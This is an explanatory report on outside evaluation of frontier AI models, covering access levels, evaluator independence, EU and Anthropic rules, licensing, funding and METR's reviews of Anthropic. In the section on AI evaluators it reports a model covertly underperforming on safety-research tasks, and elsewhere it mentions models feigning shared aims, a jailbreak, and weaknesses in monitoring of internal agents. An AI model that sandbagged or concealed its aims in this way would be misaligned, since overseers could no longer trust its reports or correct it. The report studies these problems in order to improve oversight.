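The fictional developer's testers can switch off the model's refusals, retrain it on cyberattack tasks and ask the people who built it why it failed. They can start months before release without negotiating a contract. But they work for a company that would lose $50 million if it wrongly held the model back. Their access and their employer's financial stake both come from owning the weights, because the owner controls access to them and earns the money from selling their use.

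*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several reasons a developer might hesitate to give outside evaluators the same access as its own staff. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out its size and design. An evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could misuse it, and one who works for several developers could carry know-how between them. Staff also have to supervise the evaluators. The paper argues that developers can probably manage these risks with ordinary precautions, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, and software that lets an evaluator study a model's internals without copying its weights.

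More access can reduce independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers take part voluntarily and largely set the terms, so evaluators may avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them access to its next model. This applies even to evaluators the developer doesn't pay. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, fear that such arrangements will make evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal. An evaluator who has worked inside a company for a year will know its model far better, but may find it harder to write a damaging report.

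Competence and independence conflict because few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people specialize full-time in safety evaluation, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and developers' staff often know each other and think alike about risk. An evaluator that is independent of the developer may still not be neutral, for instance if its reputation or funding depends on finding danger.

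Making a method checkable also has drawbacks. Publishing the questions in a virology test would let anyone repeat the test, but it would also let developers train models on the answers and might teach readers something dangerous.

Even highly skilled, independent evaluators can lack access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 but could not verify the filters OpenAI finally released.

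How much each quality matters also depends on the result. If an outsider reports that the fictional model solved 24 tasks, others can replay the recorded attacks and check whether they worked, so a rival or a hobbyist could supply this evidence. A low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and replaying the failed attempts can't show that the model is unable to do better, so a low score needs a more trustworthy evaluator than a high one.

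### What Anthropic and the EU require

Anthropic requires the external reviewers of its Risk Reports to have significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities. They should know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They must also have reasons to be candid, and a team does not qualify if its revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" weakens this requirement, since a team that earned 80% of its income from AI developers could still claim to meet it.

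The rules on personal conflicts are tighter. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and everyone above them in the organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

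The EU's Code of Practice generally requires companies that sign its safety chapter to have outside evaluators test their models, in addition to the companies' own evaluations. The evaluators may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company may not control how they reach their conclusions.

| | Anthropic's external reviewers | Evaluators under the EU Code |
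|---|---|---|
| Competence | Experience with dangerous-capability tests and their pitfalls | Expertise in the particular risk and experience in testing models |
| Independence | Incentives to be candid, no financial interest, no close personal ties | No dependence on the company, and policies on conflicts of interest |
| Who approves the choice | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No outside body |
| Access | A Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions | The model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, plus information and computing power |
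| Time | 30 days to comment | Enough for the test, with at least 20 business days suitable for most |
| Checking | Reviewers publish their findings | Tests must be reproducible |

Anthropic lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the company treated them. This protection is valuable, but the policy does not guarantee reviewers access to the model for testing. Without that access, a reviewer could find that the developer's argument from a score of 15 was weak but could not discover the score of 24. Anthropic may also divide a report among several reviewers, so that none sees all of it. Its chief executive and responsible officer normally make the final decision, whatever the reviewers write.

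The EU Code is stronger on testing. It forbids the company from storing or analysing the evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission, which keeps the questions usable for the next model. It is weaker on selection, because the company picks its own evaluator and the Code doesn't limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from one client.

#### When a company may skip outside tests

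One of the Code's two exemptions applies if a company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds nobody, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company might find nobody willing because it offered poor terms, so whether the exemption is justified depends on how well the company searched.

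The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a company could skip outside tests for hacking and still need them for biology. A new model qualifies if:

1. the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause that harm;
2. its scores on suitable quick benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error; and
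3. the company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have gone through the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

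This is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined, but less reassuring when the reference is an older model that no outsider had to test. Quick benchmarks also stop being informative once both models score near the maximum. If the reference solves 98 of 100 easy tasks and the new model solves 97, the new one can still be much better at real intrusions. Under the Code, the safety margin should be wide enough to cover such uncertainty, but the company judges how wide.

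If a reference model turns out to be less safe than the company believed, the company has six months to find another reference model or put the newer model through everything it skipped, and the newer model could be on sale during that time.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

When a developer says "we let outsiders test the model," the outsiders may have had a weekend with the public product or months of access to the weights. Two papers from January 2026 propose fixed meanings for such statements.

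Charnock and colleagues describe what a developer gives the evaluator:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Small updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each answer | Substantial | Large rises in ability |
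| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, with the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when release depends on the result |

The time evaluators have with a model matters as well as their level of access. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the paper, while the EU Code gives at least 20 business days as an example. A team with white-box access for four days might well learn less than one with black-box access for a month, particularly if the black-box version never refuses requests.

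The levels are meant to clarify the EU Code's call for "appropriate" measures, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three meanings to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a company could offer only AL1, the lowest level, and still claim to comply. But they recommend AL3 when a release depends on the result, as it usually does at a deployment gate.

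Brundage and colleagues rate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the whole company as well as the model:

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions through an interface, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
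| AAL-2 | Months | Some internals, samples of logs, and staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything, with authority to examine any concern | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

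A company can have a high level without being safe, since auditors could conclude at AAL-3 that its safeguards are terrible. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels were not yet feasible.

Auditors would examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can mislead. Suppose an evaluator confirms that the public version of the fictional model solves 15 tasks. The developer's own engineers may be using a version with more tools that solves 26, or the weights may be easy to steal. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the developer's own tests and check that the model on sale is the one they examined.

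Audit costs look small compared with the possible losses. In the earlier dollar example, a perfect test was worth up to $24 million, so a $1 million audit would pay for itself if it removed more than about 4% of the expected cost of a mistake. But most of that benefit goes to people outside the company, so a developer that compares the fee only with its own losses could reasonably buy less auditing than everyone else would want.

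### Accrediting and licensing evaluators

A customer who cannot judge the fictional model probably can't judge its evaluator either. Other industries use accreditors, such as UKAS, to check evaluators. The standard ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. A laboratory would report that the model solved 15 of 100 tasks and the uncertainty in that result. A certifier would decide whether this evidence meets a written requirement, and could later withdraw the certificate.

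Accreditation covers specific kinds of work, so a laboratory approved to measure lead in water can't use that approval to certify toys. Kalkar and colleagues want the same for AI, where approval to assess classroom tutors would not extend to assessing hacking ability. They also propose proficiency tests, some of them hidden among an evaluator's normal jobs. An accreditor could send out a model known to solve 30 tasks with a good harness. If an evaluator reported only 12, the test would have revealed a weakness that a certificate doesn't show.

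American lawmakers have begun to license "independent verification organisations", expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria. The laws and bills fit together rather badly so far, as Kalkar and colleagues show in a survey that runs to October 2026:

| Law or bill | Who approves evaluators | Must developers use them? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, passed September 2026 | A state agency | No |
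| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | A state department, for a pilot with up to five organisations | No, but a verified company gains supporting evidence for civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315, passed July 2026 | Nobody named, though auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | The US Department of Commerce | Yes, every six months |

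California will approve evaluators, but no developer has to hire one. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors without naming anyone to approve them. A company could choose a California-approved organisation for its Illinois audit, though the table lists no requirement to do so.

#### Are the standards too young?

An accreditor normally compares a laboratory's work with an accepted method, but no such method exists for deciding whether a model can break into a well-defended company. Kalkar and colleagues concede that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. Licensing now could give weak tests official approval and discourage evaluators from trying better ones. For example, an accredited laboratory that followed the original benchmark would have certified GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5%, which a better harness later raised to 71%.

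The proposal is to introduce requirements for evaluators in stages. An approving body can already check whether evaluators have technical and specialist knowledge, keep proper records, protect secrets and declare conflicts of interest. It can require proven methods as researchers establish them. Until then, evaluators would have to say when no reliable method exists for a question. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a proper finding, so a developer could not get a good result by withholding information.

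The reply is convincing on conflicts of interest and record-keeping, which do not depend on the science, but less convincing on the score itself. A licence of this kind would show that qualified people had worked carefully, but many readers would take it to mean that the model was safe. Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard: standardise the steps of an audit, but leave auditors free to choose their methods and change scope when they find something unexpected. That makes results harder to compare, but comparability is of little use if the audits underestimate a model's dangerous abilities.

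Waiting has a cost as well. Developers already quote outside evaluations, and without any licensing they decide for themselves who counts as an evaluator.

### Who pays and who chooses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on other writers, argue that as a result, ratings stopped reflecting the real risk. Investors still relied on the ratings, and lost heavily when house prices fell. The agencies may also have made honest mistakes about the housing market, so the way they were paid probably does not explain the whole failure.

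A developer can distort results by choosing among honest evaluators, just as it can by retesting and keeping the lowest score. Under the original cut-off of 20, a model with a true rate of 25% passes about 10% of the time with one evaluator, but 27% of the time if the developer hires three and publishes only the lowest score. Publicly listing every evaluation a developer commissions before the results are known would reveal when scores had been withheld.

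Financial auditing has a partial remedy. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of US public companies and inspects their work. The act also bars auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit. Companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, but they still hire and pay their own auditors. The board is therefore a precedent for supervising evaluators, though a poor one for taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

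Drug regulation is a closer model. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but they do not choose who reviews their drugs. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Developers would pay into a compulsory fund. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Part of the money would be reserved for repeating disputed tests, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

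This removes the incentive to please a client. It also gives one administrator power over which evaluators get work, so politicians or developers would have good reason to try to influence that administrator. The evaluator still depends on the developer for access unless the law compels it.

A simpler rule limits how much of an evaluator's income may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields commonly use 10% or 15%. With clients of equal size, an evaluator needs at least seven to meet a 15% limit and ten to meet a 10% limit. METR's comparison of safety frameworks covers only twelve developers. If two evaluators split them evenly, each would have six clients, and each client would provide about 17% of its evaluator's income, above either limit. Evaluators could stay within the limit by taking other work or grants, or regulators could set it higher.

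Insurers could also pay for evaluations. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants an accurate estimate of the risk, because it loses money if the estimate is too low. This arrangement works best for ordinary harms. An insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has much less reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. But they want progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026, before the industry comes to depend on it.

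### AI systems as evaluators

AI already does much of the work in an evaluation. Software can run 100 cyberattack tasks, and a strong model can build a harness for a weaker one. When each task has a definite answer, such as a password hidden on the target computer, a person can easily check the result. A judgment about whether a developer's affirmative case is convincing is harder to check because it has no definite answer.

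*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research was better. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test used only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

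On the resulting 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Baig, Joren and Benton report in the accompanying paper that the lowest-scoring model agreed about 41% of the time. Random guessing would match Fable 5's score of 55 out of 92, or beat it, about 4% of the time. Because Fable 5 was the best of several models, even its small lead over chance is doubtful.

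Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the test, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the test is too small to rank the models reliably.

The 77% human figure applies to pairs selected because the difference seemed clear, and researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. Both might have done better with more effort.

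Training a model specifically to judge may help more than general ability. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested how well AI judges predict scientists' preferences between research ideas. The best ready-made judge scored between 49% and 55% on novelty, feasibility and probability. A small model trained on scientists' ratings beat the 61% rate at which people agreed with each other. However, this model learned to predict what scientists prefer, while an evaluator has to notice when the scientists are wrong.

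Independence is also a problem, because every strong model comes from a developer, often one that sells the model under test or competes with the company that does. A model can also do poor work without being told to. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, and that it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as work to improve AI abilities. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic, and suggested that the model found the safety tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly.

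If an AI evaluator held back in the same proportion while attacking the fictional network tasks, it would report 15 where full effort would have found 24. Its reasoning might not reveal this, because the model's reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform in most of the sessions OpenAI examined.

AI systems do have one possible advantage as evaluators, because a developer might let a model read secrets that it would not show a person, and have it pass on only a summary. Brundage and colleagues mention this option, but someone would still have to check that the developer had not influenced the summary. For now, an AI system is best used as an evaluator's tool, with a person or organisation answerable for the result. People can replay its successful attacks, so these can count as evidence at once, but its failed attempts should count for little.

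### Fifteen or twenty-four?

Suppose the developer's testers find that the fictional model solves 15 of 100 tasks, and an outside evaluator with a better harness finds that it solves 24 of another 100. Under the original cut-off of 20, the model would be cleared on the first score but held back on the second. The stricter cut-off of 11 would hold it back on either score, so a wide safety margin also prevents some disputes.

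Chance might explain the gap. The two tests together give a rate of 39 out of 200, or 19.5%. If both set-ups were equally good and both sets of tasks equally hard, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.195 × 0.805 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.056

The observed difference of 0.09 is 1.6 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11), which is too often to rule chance out. This 11% is not the probability that the harness made no difference. Better harnesses usually raise scores, so the harness is still the more likely explanation. With the same percentages on 200 tasks each, p would fall to about 0.02.

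Testing on the same 100 tasks would tell the two sides more, because neither could have had an easier set. Tasks that both harnesses solve, or both fail, say nothing about which harness is better. Only the others count, and if the harnesses were equally good, each of those would be as likely to favour one as the other. The result depends on how far the two scores overlap:

| Solved by both | Only by the first | Only by the second | p |
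|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 9 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 11 | 20 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the second harness solves every task the first does and nine more, which would almost never happen by chance. In the last row, running both harnesses on the same tasks hardly helps to distinguish them. More worryingly, it shows that they solved 35 tasks between them, so an attacker who tried both could do far better than either score suggests.

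To let an outside evaluator repeat its test, the developer would have to hand over its tasks, which risks a leak. The tasks could also have a common flaw. For example, if all 100 are too short to resemble a real intrusion, the two evaluators will agree on a score that means little. It would be worth having the outside evaluator run its own tasks as well.

Averaging the two scores makes no sense if the first is low only because of a weak harness, and the result, 19.5, would just clear the model. Letting the developer choose between them is worse. Taking the highest score is better, because a genuine success shows what the model can do, but as a fixed rule it would block too many safe models. A model with a true success rate of 15% has about a 29% chance of scoring 20 or more at least once in three tests.

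A fairer rule would treat the higher score as a reason to stop and test again. The developer could publish the following before any testing starts:

1. Both sides confirm that they tested the same version of the model, and reviewers remove any successes that came from cheating or faulty tasks.
2. If either corrected score is 20 or more, the developer delays release or limits the model to vetted customers.
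3. An evaluator that neither side chose runs the stronger harness on 400 fresh tasks, and that result decides.

With the earlier limit of 66 tasks out of 400, this last test would stop nearly every model with a true rate of 25% and pass about four in five of those with a true rate of 15%. The reserve that Kalkar and colleagues propose could pay for the test, and their fund administrator could choose the evaluator. The EU Code's appendix on evaluations has no such rule for conflicting results, so a company that signs the Code has to weigh those results itself.

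The developer might object that real attackers will not have such a good harness. That can be true if the evaluator spent millions of dollars on it or relied on secret information about the model. Otherwise, the developer should have to explain why nobody else could build a harness as good as the outside team's.

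## Who evaluates frontier models now, and what force their findings have

In late 2026, an outside evaluator that scored the fictional model at 24 could report the score to the developer and perhaps the public, but could not itself stop the release.

Developers' own staff do most of the testing. Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test some models, as do government bodies such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The testing times below come mostly from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models.

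| Who tests | Who grants access | Time in published cases | Who pays | Can a finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | The developer | From training until after release | The developer | Yes, if the company's leaders act on it |
| METR | The developer | One to three weeks for a model, 11 weeks for a study of one company | Donors, with free tokens from developers | No |
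| Apollo Research | The developer | Under two weeks for one model, four months for a project at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies the computing for that project | No |
| UK AISI | The developer | Three working days to eight days | The British government | No |
| CAISI | The developer | About a week | The US government | Not directly, but other agencies can act |

The EU's AI Office can restrict access to a model by law, but so far it has publicly done no more than request information.

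### Who lets the testers in, and who pays them

A developer's own evidence has the most direct effect because the people who gather it work for the people who decide. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own alignment tests. Anthropic's staff decided which biological threshold Claude Opus 5.5 had reached. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that they treated it as able to help make known weapons but not new ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. To find out how serious those weaknesses were, an outsider who disagreed would have needed access that only Anthropic could grant.

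Most of METR's funding comes from donations. Its backers include foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR could therefore survive a dispute with Anthropic financially, but might lose the access its work depends on.

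The list of model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows that dependence. METR did 12 of the 15 evaluations in partnership with the model's developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which evaluators can test without permission because anyone can download the weights.

UK AISI is publicly funded and can draw on the government's knowledge of national security threats, but it too has relied on companies to give it access to models before release. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it changed its name in February 2025, the institute judged the science too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. It saw its role as providing independent evidence and working with developers to improve their safeguards.

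American officials are similarly careful about what a test result means. In July 2026 NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, opened a separate programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme starts with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, and that a published result does not count as government approval.

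### How long outsiders get with a model

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected published testing times up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it. The list omits models whose developers gave no duration, so the times it gives may not be typical. The last row of the table below comes from METR (2026), whose summary also appeared in Anthropic's system card.

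| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | System card |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | System card |
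| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | System card |

None of these tests clearly lasted the 20 business days that the EU Code considers enough for most evaluations. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August.

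According to UK AISI's early description of its methods, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Adding manual work to bring out a model's abilities takes one to two weeks, and the most thorough assessments can take several weeks. Three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 therefore left time for automated tests and little else, unless the institute had prepared much of the work on earlier models.

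Apollo Research got its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second one two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment, because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Anthropic released the model on or close to schedule, since nothing obliged it to wait for Apollo.

Longer tests require more specialists, and there aren't many. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. METR's website lists 25 technical staff apart from its leaders, so six-person teams at four developers would occupy nearly all of them. Teams at all twelve developers with published frameworks would need 72 people.

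METR already seems to be choosing depth over breadth. It lists nine model evaluations for 2025 but only two for 2026, one in June and one in September, while it spent much more time examining companies' risk reports and internal systems. That is probably a good use of scarce staff, since a week with a finished model reveals little about how the company uses stronger models internally. It also means METR tests few new models before release.

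### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) published its review in May, three months after Opus 4.6's release, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could affect the answers. Earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic's summary of the results also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research well before it automated all of it,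 a possibility Anthropic's argument had left out.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise its report. The review thus improved the argument for a decision Anthropic had already carried out.

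METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

In September, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 to learn whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The five tasks included a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic's system card reported no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI and described external testing as consistent with this. But METR had warned that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Readers who saw only the executive summary could easily have mistaken a preliminary test for an outside check of the threshold.

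METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered another part of the August report. It was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic's feedback.

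#### A factor just under two

The August report also claimed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's threshold for automated research was a doubling, so the public report seemed to place Anthropic safely below it.

In the less reassuring private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

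Anthropic's public statement accurately described its best estimate but understated how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3 and is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not to a level that readers could ignore.

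METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. The two findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. Anthropic could therefore have told the public how close its models were to the threshold without admitting that they were dangerous.

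#### What METR meant by twice as fast

On the same day, METR published a separate estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

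The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. If it had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, a rate 1.9 times as high would mean 19 points a year, or nearly two years of earlier progress in one. The results depended a good deal on the method:

| Analysis | Rate compared with before October 2025 |
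|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it is narrower than METR's real uncertainty. The figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

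METR combined this measurement with interviews and evidence it could not publish. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The limit to well-specified tasks is important because a program that passes or fails its tests is much easier to score than a decision about which experiment to run next.

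METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up in progress. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before, METR's guess implies that it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Researchers told METR that most of the help came from AI assisting people, and that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

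The evidence for a substantial acceleration is fairly strong because benchmark scores, interviews and internal data all support it. There is much weaker evidence that the figure is exactly two, which made the finding hard to apply to a threshold set at two. It was still far more informative than the August report.

#### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and reveal where they depended on missing material. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

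METR, as quoted by thezvi, saw no strong evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress in the following 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. An outside expert might have found a mistake in that part of the analysis, but the redactions made this nearly impossible.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also wrote that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his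 own.

His argument about risk is serious, because a precise account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to every competitor. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. thezvi suggests Congress should subpoena the full report. Lawmakers or regulators could then read it in confidence and check METR's reasoning without giving the details to rivals, although the public would still have to trust those officials.

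Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, is more sceptical of reviews that ask the public for trust. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" claims about loss of control, because companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could prove false and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Readers can rely on an expert's signature in a mature field because they know which method the expert followed. Experts are still working out how to measure loss-of-control risk, so others need to see the evidence to help improve the methods.

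METR's work had limits besides the redactions. Anthropic had agreed to a check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but stopped the check before METR reached a conclusion. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

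#### What a reviewer can do without a veto

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. The report may have prompted that declaration, but it did not interrupt releases. The safety documentation for Mythos 5.2 came out four days after the report.

This is weak evidence that Anthropic would ignore a serious objection, because METR did not make one. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, so even a reviewer with a veto would have had little reason to use it. Better evidence will come when a reviewer finds the risk from a valuable new model unacceptable and the company disagrees.

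A reviewer without a veto can also get problems fixed. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reported patching those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified the patches.

When a reviewer's only power is to persuade, its right to publish matters a great deal. METR's terms varied widely over five months:

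| Work | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model for 10 business days | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
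| Study of Anthropic's pace, November 2026 | Internal data and staff | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
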